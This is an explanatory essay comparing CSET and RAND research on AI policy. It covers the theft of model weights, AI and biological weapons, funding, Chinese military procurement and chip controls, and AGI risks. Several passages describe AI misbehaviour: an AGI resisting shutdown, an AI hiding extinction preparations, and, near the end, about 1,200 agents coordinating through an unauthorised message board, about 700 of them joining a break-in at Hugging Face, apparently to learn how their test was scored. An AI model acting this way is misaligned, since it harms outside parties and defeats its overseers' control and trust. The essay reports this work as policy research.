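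The papers fit only loosely into a division between measurement at CSET and the design of controls at RAND. *Silicon Twist* ended with a proposal, and the cloud study designed two controls in legal detail. The two groups differed more clearly in what they took for granted. CSET took existing law, allies and markets as given and asked whether a control would do more good than harm. It often concluded that the control would not. RAND asked what engineers would have to build for a control to work, and it paid more attention to sabotage than to trade.

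### Stealing a finished model

Controls on chips matter less if a rival can copy a finished model. Sella Nevo, Jeff Alstott and four co-authors addressed this problem in *Securing AI Model Weights*, which RAND's Meselson Center produced using gifts. A thief who takes the weights gets the product of all the data, algorithms and compute that went into the model, and can run it for a fraction of a cent per word, with no restrictions or monitoring. Weights are also easier to guard than ideas, because they fill terabytes of storage, whereas an engineer can memorize a model's design.

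RAND interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them senior staff at frontier AI companies. From the interviews and published sources, it listed 38 ways to steal model weights or make progress toward stealing them. These ranged from attacks on outdated software to bribery, planted job candidates and military takeover, and the great majority had happened somewhere. The experts rated how feasible each attack was for five classes of attacker, and RAND defined five corresponding security levels.

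| Security level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Cybercrime groups and insiders |
| 4 | The most capable state agencies, in their routine operations |
| 5 | The same agencies, when the theft is a top priority |

A defence belongs to the lowest level whose attackers could plausibly carry out the attack it blocks. Eight of the 38 attacks were probably beyond the first three classes of attacker but feasible for states, so the defences against them appear only at levels 4 and 5. From level 3, a company would have staff use the model through interfaces that make the weights hard to copy. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a 2026 attempt to turn level 5 into working requirements, says only that such a system "could plausibly thwart" the best attackers.

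The ratings are rough. Most experts commented on only a minority of the attacks, and RAND reported the overall tendency of their views instead of a strict average. The experts largely agreed about ordinary hacking, but much less about physical break-ins, spying and what states can do. RAND thought the ratings might well be too low, because the most capable states keep their successes secret.

The report does not name the donors behind the gifts. Its acknowledgements list Matheny and Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, among those who helped with editing, reviewing and strategic thinking, but do not specify what Karnofsky contributed.

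RAND has kept building on the framework. Another report described ways to get companies to comply, including a government-enforced standard for high-risk developers, a federal programme that authorises developers to supply the government, and certification by an industry group. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, July 2026) extended the five levels to the know-how that the 2024 report had set aside as harder to protect. It listed 44 attacks and made compartmentalisation the main defence, so that few people know a complete method. A brief conversation can give away an idea, and companies at the top two levels might have to isolate their facilities and restrict remote work, travel and communication.

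Lohn and Musser briefly discussed model security in a CSET paper about compute, two years before RAND's report. Their concern differed from RAND's: they feared that a few rich organisations would monopolise the largest models, and they wanted owners to give vetted researchers access. They accepted that owners must balance access against security, and doubted that any firm rule could settle how. Unlike RAND's report, the paper did not analyse attackers or defences.

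### AI and biological weapons

RAND's main study of biological weapons, *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), was an experiment to test whether language models helped people plan an attack. Teams of three researchers played groups such as a doomsday cult or a terrorist faction. In each of four scenarios, one team had only the internet, and two had the internet and a language model. Three more teams with different mixes of skills joined one of the scenarios, for a total of 15. Each team had seven weeks, and up to 80 hours of work per member, to write a plan.

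Eight experts, four in biology and four in security, scored every plan from 1 to 9 for biological feasibility and again for operational feasibility. Mouton and colleagues combined the two scores with a geometric mean (the square root of their product), because an attack must be feasible in both ways to succeed. A plan scoring 9 and 1 gets a 3, whereas an ordinary average would give it a 5.

Teams with a language model did not produce plans that were significantly more viable than those of teams with only the internet. The models gave some troubling answers, but these mostly repeated what anybody could find online. RAND concluded that the models of the time had not measurably changed the risk. But the experiment had only four internet-only teams, so it could easily have missed a modest effect. Mouton and colleagues thought that differences between the teams probably mattered much more than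 access to a model. They tested models from summer 2023 and did not measure how far those models were from being useful to an attacker.

The finding ran counter to warnings that had circulated among effective altruists. *RAND report finds no effect of current LLMs on viability of…*, a post on the movement's main online forum, shared it because the poster had passed on earlier claims of danger and thought it "important to boost this negative result". The finding also did not confirm the fears of RAND's largest AI donor.

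Mouton and colleagues' result for the models of 2023 is a poor guide to later ones. In 2025 RAND published *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, by Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey. Earlier safety assessments had relied on the idea that weapons work requires hands-on skill that nobody can learn from text. Brent and McKelvey argued that this barrier was lower than the assessments assumed and that existing tests understated what models could do. AI companies were growing more worried too. According to EA Crux Project's *Bioweapons*, an online summary, OpenAI's o3 ranked in the 94th percentile among expert virologists, and Anthropic put stronger protections on Claude Opus 4 because of biological concerns. A high score on virology questions does not show that a model can produce a workable plan, so none of this proves that Mouton and colleagues were wrong about the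 models of 2023.

CSET had left biotechnology to Johns Hopkins in 2019, but by December 2023 it had a biorisk researcher, Steph Batalis. Her explainer *AI and Biorisk* compared biological threats with and without AI but included no experiment. A year later, her *Anticipating Biological Risk* traced the routes to biological harm, with or without AI, and the measures that could block them. Her approach depends less than RAND's on how good current models are, since a safeguard on dangerous materials works whether an attacker learns from a chatbot or a textbook. But officials can't use it to judge how much a new model adds to the danger, which Mouton and colleagues set out to measure.

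## Funding, China and artificial general intelligence since 2025

Jim Mitre was the first director of RAND's Global and Emerging Risks division, which has six research centres. Sella Nevo heads the Center on AI, Security, and Technology. Joel Predd heads the Center for the Geopolitics of AGI, or artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches humans across the full range of intellectual tasks. Jude Blanchette heads the China Research Center, and Marie Jones and Anthony Vassalo direct the RAND Forecasting Initiative. The other centres cover American grand strategy and the long-range future of humanity.

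Helen Toner, the only founder of CSET who had worked for Open Philanthropy, became its interim executive director on 2 September 2025, succeeding Dewey Murdick. According to CSET (2025), she had been directing its strategy and a multimillion-dollar programme of grants for technical research. She still had the interim title in April 2026, but CSET now lists her as executive director. In CSET's *Helen Toner wants to be the people's voice*, an extract from a Fast Company interview, she put the staff at 50, about the same as in 2021.

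### Who pays for each

Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, is the main donor the two share. CSET's *Funding Policy* lists donors in bands by amount, and Open Philanthropy is the only one in the top band, for gifts of $10 million or more. The foundation's own records show about $102 million in grants to CSET. Six donors gave between $1 million and $10 million: Craig Falls, Google.org, the Musk Foundation, the NobleReach Foundation, the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation and the Hewlett Foundation. If every donor except Open Philanthropy had given the maximum for its band, those gifts would total about $66 million, so Open Philanthropy must have supplied at least 60% of CSET's donations, assuming the bands count every gift since 2019.

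Most technology companies gave much less. Apple, Microsoft, Scale AI and Google Research each gave between $15,000 and $200,000, and Nvidia gave less than $15,000. Nvidia, which sells the chips whose export CSET studies, has the most obvious interest in CSET's conclusions, but its gift was tiny, and CSET researchers have argued against selling its best chips to China. Google.org, Google's charitable arm, gave at least $1 million, which is harder to dismiss as a possible influence. Richard Danzig, the former Navy secretary, was also among the smallest donors.

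RAND lists 19 philanthropic supporters of its division but doesn't say how much each gave. They include Coefficient Giving, Good Ventures and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who has long funded work on extinction risk. Also on the list are Founders Pledge, Longview and the German group Effektiv Spenden, which advise donors and have roots in effective altruism. No leading AI company is listed, but the list covers only philanthropy and leaves out the government clients who pay for most of RAND's work. Judging by the two organizations' lists, RAND's division has a wider range of donors who worry about catastrophic risk, while CSET has added companies and general-purpose foundations to its one dominant funder.

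Both organisations have rules on conflicts of interest. CSET's employees must disclose outside interests that overlap with their work. The centre reviews its register of these interests twice a year and at the start of each project, and can remove a researcher from a project. RAND screens projects, requires staff to disclose conflicts and publishes who funds its research. These rules address researchers' private interests better than donors' influence over which subjects get funded. On donors' influence, CSET says its subjects come from policymakers' questions and its own staff's ideas.

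In May 2025 Open Philanthropy gave RAND another $2.5 million to spend at Matheny's discretion. He divided it among the same kinds of project as before, according to Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)*. The gift brought the foundation's recorded total for RAND since April 2023 to $32 million.

The Audacious Project, a funding programme housed at the conference organisation TED, raised about $38 million for Canary, a new joint project of RAND and METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. About $17 million was for METR, according to its *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024). The remaining amount, about $21 million and presumably for RAND, is twice Open Philanthropy's largest gift. The two groups are developing tests to run before a model's release, covering deliberate misuse and the risks of a model acting on its own.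 In RAND's *Canary*, Matheny called the project RAND's first to assess frontier systems "while still in development".

### What the Chinese military wants to buy

CSET's largest recent study of China and AI, *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), reused the method of *Silicon Twist*, CSET's 2022 study of Chinese military purchases. The researchers collected more than 9,000 AI-related requests for bids that the People's Liberation Army (PLA) published in 2023 and 2024. They found the requests with keyword searches and a language model, and used the model to translate them into English. They then read a large subset themselves, checking the translations against the Chinese.

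The PLA was looking mainly for systems to gather information, support commanders' decisions and guide weapons to targets. It wanted software to predict social unrest from news and social media, tools for making and detecting deepfakes, and sensors to find American ships and submarines. In one request, it asked for a system that could control more than 80 aircraft at once over more than 200 miles. Chinese planners want AI to help with decisions partly because they see weaknesses in their own officer corps.

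A request for bids shows what a military unit wants, which may differ from what it gets. Most of the budgets were small and the deadlines short, often three to six months, which suggests the projects were experiments. The researchers found no requests for major weapons and had no access to classified documents. They left out references to individual requests because the material was sensitive and no longer online, so outsiders cannot easily check their interpretation.

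Probasco and colleagues concluded that looser export controls would help the PLA. Two of them, McFaul and Bresnick, made the argument in more detail in April 2026 in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, which described two ways American chips reach the Chinese military. Congress was then considering tighter restrictions, and the Trump administration had opened a way to license sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China the previous December.

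One way the PLA seeks American chips is by trying to buy them directly. In May 2025 a PLA laboratory asked for sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, which the United States does not allow China to buy freely, to do modelling work with two Chinese language models. A July 2024 request for supercomputer time required the supplier to offer Nvidia's V100 or A100 chips. McFaul and Bresnick found hundreds of requests for advanced American hardware between 2023 and 2026. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has said that the PLA "simply can't rely" on American chips. The requests show that some units still want them, but not how many they obtained.

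The other way is through commercial models. DeepSeek and other Chinese companies train them on American chips, and military units then adopt them. One unit wanted DeepSeek's software to help command a group of unmanned vehicles, and another wanted it for a cyber training system with "intelligent attack" functions. McFaul and Bresnick inferred that slowing China's commercial developers would also slow its military.

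That inference is reasonable but incomplete. Many of the requests specified domestic technology, and some Chinese developers were already moving to Huawei's chips. The PLA can also use any open model whose weights it can download, wherever the developer trained it. Chip controls would then hold the PLA back only to the extent that the best Chinese models suit its purposes better than open models from elsewhere.

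In 2022, CSET warned that an embargo on AI chips could prove counterproductive. Its advice has since become firmer, but the policy under discussion has also changed. By 2026, its researchers were objecting to the relaxation of controls on advanced chips.

### Distillation and the sale of chips

Toner testified to the Senate Judiciary Committee on 22 April 2026 about distillation, another way for Chinese companies to benefit from American AI. A developer distills a model by using its outputs to improve another model. Companies routinely distill their own models into smaller, cheaper versions, and developers now often use distillation to produce training data. American companies object when competitors distill their models, which breaks their terms of service. Anthropic reported that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had used more than 24,000 accounts for over 16 million exchanges with its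 models.

In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, Toner (2026) accepted that distillation was helping Chinese developers but doubted that it was the main reason they kept up. She argued that Chinese researchers were inventive and that a company that distils a model still has to do the rest of the training itself. She thought theft of model weights was a bigger danger.

Toner gave examples of other thefts. In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messages and took details of how it developed its technology. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding of stealing confidential material from Google, much of it about AI chips. Hackers had also just taken four terabytes of data from Mercor, which supplies training data to leading American companies. She cited RAND's 2024 report on model weights as evidence that companies could improve their security immediately.

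She therefore advised Congress against measures aimed only at distillation, which could block legitimate customers or take staff away from detecting cyberattacks. She wanted the government to share intelligence with AI companies and to clarify that antitrust law allows them to cooperate on defence. She also wanted companies to have clearer legal authority to vet and monitor staff, without driving away foreign researchers.

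She was blunter about chip sales. Asked about the H200 decision, she called control of chips and computing power "really the best lever we have in AI competition with China", according to *Durbin Questions Witnesses During Senate Judiciary Committee Hearing* (2026), from Senator Dick Durbin's office. She was encouraged that few chips had been sold so far. Mark Cohen, a law professor at the same hearing, thought that selling the chips was highly problematic but that refusing might be worse.

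RAND's 2024 proposal to build controls into chips offers a compromise on sales, but the PLA's requests expose a weakness. A limit on how many chips a buyer can connect would not hinder a laboratory that wants sixteen to run an existing model. An operating licence that expires would deal with that case if the issuer knew who was using the chip.

CSET has since studied controls of this kind too. In *Tracking AI Chips* (September 2026), Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen examined whether regulators could verify a chip's location, and at what cost. Location checks would help to catch smugglers but would not by themselves limit what a lawful buyer does with a chip. Both organisations agree that controlling compute matters, and both have studied technical ways to enforce the controls. RAND's engineers asked how to make some sales safe, while CSET's China analysts have concentrated on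 the military risks of selling.

In November 2026 the government extended its controls to rented chips. The law firm Morrison Foerster described the rule that month in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...*. Since 19 November, advanced AI chips have required a licence if they are for data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Licensing the chips seems to avoid the legal difficulty that CNAS (2023) and CSET raised when they advised against a general control on Chinese cloud customers. CSET's warning about foreign providers and Chinese chips still applies.

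McFaul and Bresnick's findings give some support to the rule's aim. If the PLA adopts commercial models, it can benefit when a Chinese company trains one in a foreign data centre. But McFaul and Bresnick took no position on particular bills, and the supercomputer request they found does not show that the military was renting chips abroad. The similarity between their reasoning and the rule is not evidence that CSET influenced the rule.

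### RAND's five problems of AGI

RAND's main framework for thinking about AGI comes from a February 2025 paper by Mitre and Predd. Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, presented it to a Senate subcommittee that March. He asked the senators to imagine an AI company announcing a model that could do the work of a million of the best programmers "at the touch of a button". The government would then face five problems:

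- AGI might suddenly give one country a decisive weapon. Mitre's example was a cyberattack so thorough that the victim could not retaliate in kind.
- It might shift the balance of power more gradually, as armed forces adopt it at scale. It could change whether hiding is easier than finding, for instance, or whether a few precise weapons beat many cheap ones.
- It might guide people without expertise through the steps of making dangerous weapons, such as destructive malware.
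- An AGI might act independently, against its designers' intentions. In the extreme case it would resist being turned off, because that would stop it from achieving its objective.
- The race to build AGI might itself cause a war, if a country attacked early because it feared what a rival was about to achieve.

Mitre did not estimate the likelihood of any of these or say when AGI would arrive. He thought AGI plausible enough, and its consequences serious enough, to justify planning. RAND's *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* similarly starts from the premise that nobody can know exactly how AI will develop, and recommends that policymakers debate competing strategies in advance.

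Mitre also stressed that progress on one of these problems could make another worse, according to NSI's summary of his remarks, *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025). For example, a government that rushed to build AGI so that no rival could get a decisive weapon first would give its rivals more reason to strike early. Open Philanthropy had a similar concern when it funded CSET's launch. RAND took the subject further in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection produced with the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House.

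RAND also runs exercises called "Day After AGI", in which participants act as the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that advises the president in a crisis. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on a set of these exercises built around a scenario named "Two Moonshots". Each scenario presents an immediate crisis that is also a sign of larger changes to come. Someone playing the national security adviser leads the discussion, and the group recommends a response. The exercises can reveal decisions that officials are unprepared to make, but not how likely the crisis is.

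Researchers at both organisations have questioned whether getting ahead in AI is enough. Mitre told the senators that adopting a technology well has historically mattered more than inventing it first. In RAND's *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) argued that resilience and risk management should be central to a competitive AI strategy. Two months later, Andrew Lohn pointed out in CSET's *Artificial Intelligence in Competition* that winning the AI race does not guarantee economic, social or military benefits, and described six ways a lead might be turned into such benefits.

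### Could AI kill everyone?

In a study published in May 2025, Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at RAND, led an engineer and a mathematician in examining whether AI could cause human extinction. He described the work in a Scientific American article, *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* The team was sceptical of the danger and of attempts to estimate its probability. They hypothesised that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, and tried to prove themselves wrong. They considered only whether an AI could kill every human, not whether it would try, and excluded disasters that killed most people but not all.

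The team examined nuclear war, disease and climate change. It concluded that nuclear weapons would not kill everyone, even if an AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads. People are too numerous and too scattered for the explosions to reach them all. Fires in the most fuel-dense places would produce less ash than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all the usable farmland.

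Disease was a plausible extinction threat. Vermeer thought a few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species, and a pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive. To leave fewer than 4,000 out of eight billion, it would have to kill more than 99.99995%. The team thought a combination of engineered pathogens could probably kill nearly everyone exposed, and that an AI could spread them quickly around the world. The AI would still have to reach communities that had isolated themselves.

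Some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and last for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred million tonnes of them, less than the world's yearly output of plastic, could make the whole planet uninhabitable, whereas ordinary global warming would leave some places habitable, if only near the poles. To cause this, an AI would have to organise the production of these gases without international monitors stopping it.

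Vermeer's team concluded that to cause human extinction, an AI would have to adopt extinction as an objective, gain control of the necessary physical systems, persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing, and keep running after society collapsed. The team thought somebody could plausibly build such an AI, perhaps unintentionally. Vermeer nevertheless opposed halting AI development, because people value its benefits and the danger is highly uncertain. He recommended fewer nuclear weapons, restrictions on the most potent greenhouse gases, better pandemic surveillance and more research on AI safety.

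The study is useful because it identifies specific obstacles to extinction in place of a vague fear, but two of its choices limit how reassuring it is. It covers known threats, so it excludes any weapon that only a far more capable AI could invent. It also requires the AI to have extinction as its goal. In Mitre's account of lost control, an AI resists shutdown because being turned off would interfere with some other goal. Such an AI could do enormous harm without intending to kill everyone.

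### AI research by AI, and the break-ins of 2026

Toner said in 2019 that she did not consider general AI in her day job, but by 2026 she was discussing it in testimony to Congress. She told senators that AI companies intended to build AGI and then systems far more capable than people, and that AI at that level would transform the economy and international order even if the companies' timetables were too optimistic.

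Toner was particularly concerned about companies using AI to do AI research. CSET held a workshop on the subject and published its report, *When AI Builds AI*, in January 2026. The fear is that each system could help build a better one, in a feedback loop too fast for people to follow. Toner wanted companies to share data on how much of their research AI was already doing, so that such a loop could not develop in secret.

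She also proposed that companies share the results of safety tests, the goals they train their models to pursue and their reasons for thinking their precautions adequate. The law would protect employees who reported dangers. Companies could give sensitive test results to the government, and an independent auditor could inspect other material inside the company under a confidentiality agreement. Toner argued that little of this would help a competitor, because the most valuable trade secrets concern how to build a model.

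Three months after Toner's testimony, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents ran on models including GPT-5.6 Sol and one that OpenAI had not released, according to Scientific American. Outsiders could hardly have known what the unreleased model could do, which is the lack of visibility Toner had warned about. She argued in Fortune that the attack revealed a major blind spot in AI policy. In August she discussed on Australian television whether AI was advancing faster than its safeguards, according to CSET.

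RAND's partner METR investigated the break-in and published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* in August 2026. It found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated through an unauthorised message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to find out how OpenAI was scoring their test. The agents did harm while pursuing an ordinary goal, as in Mitre's fourth problem, and showed no sign of the deliberate hostility that Vermeer's scenarios require.
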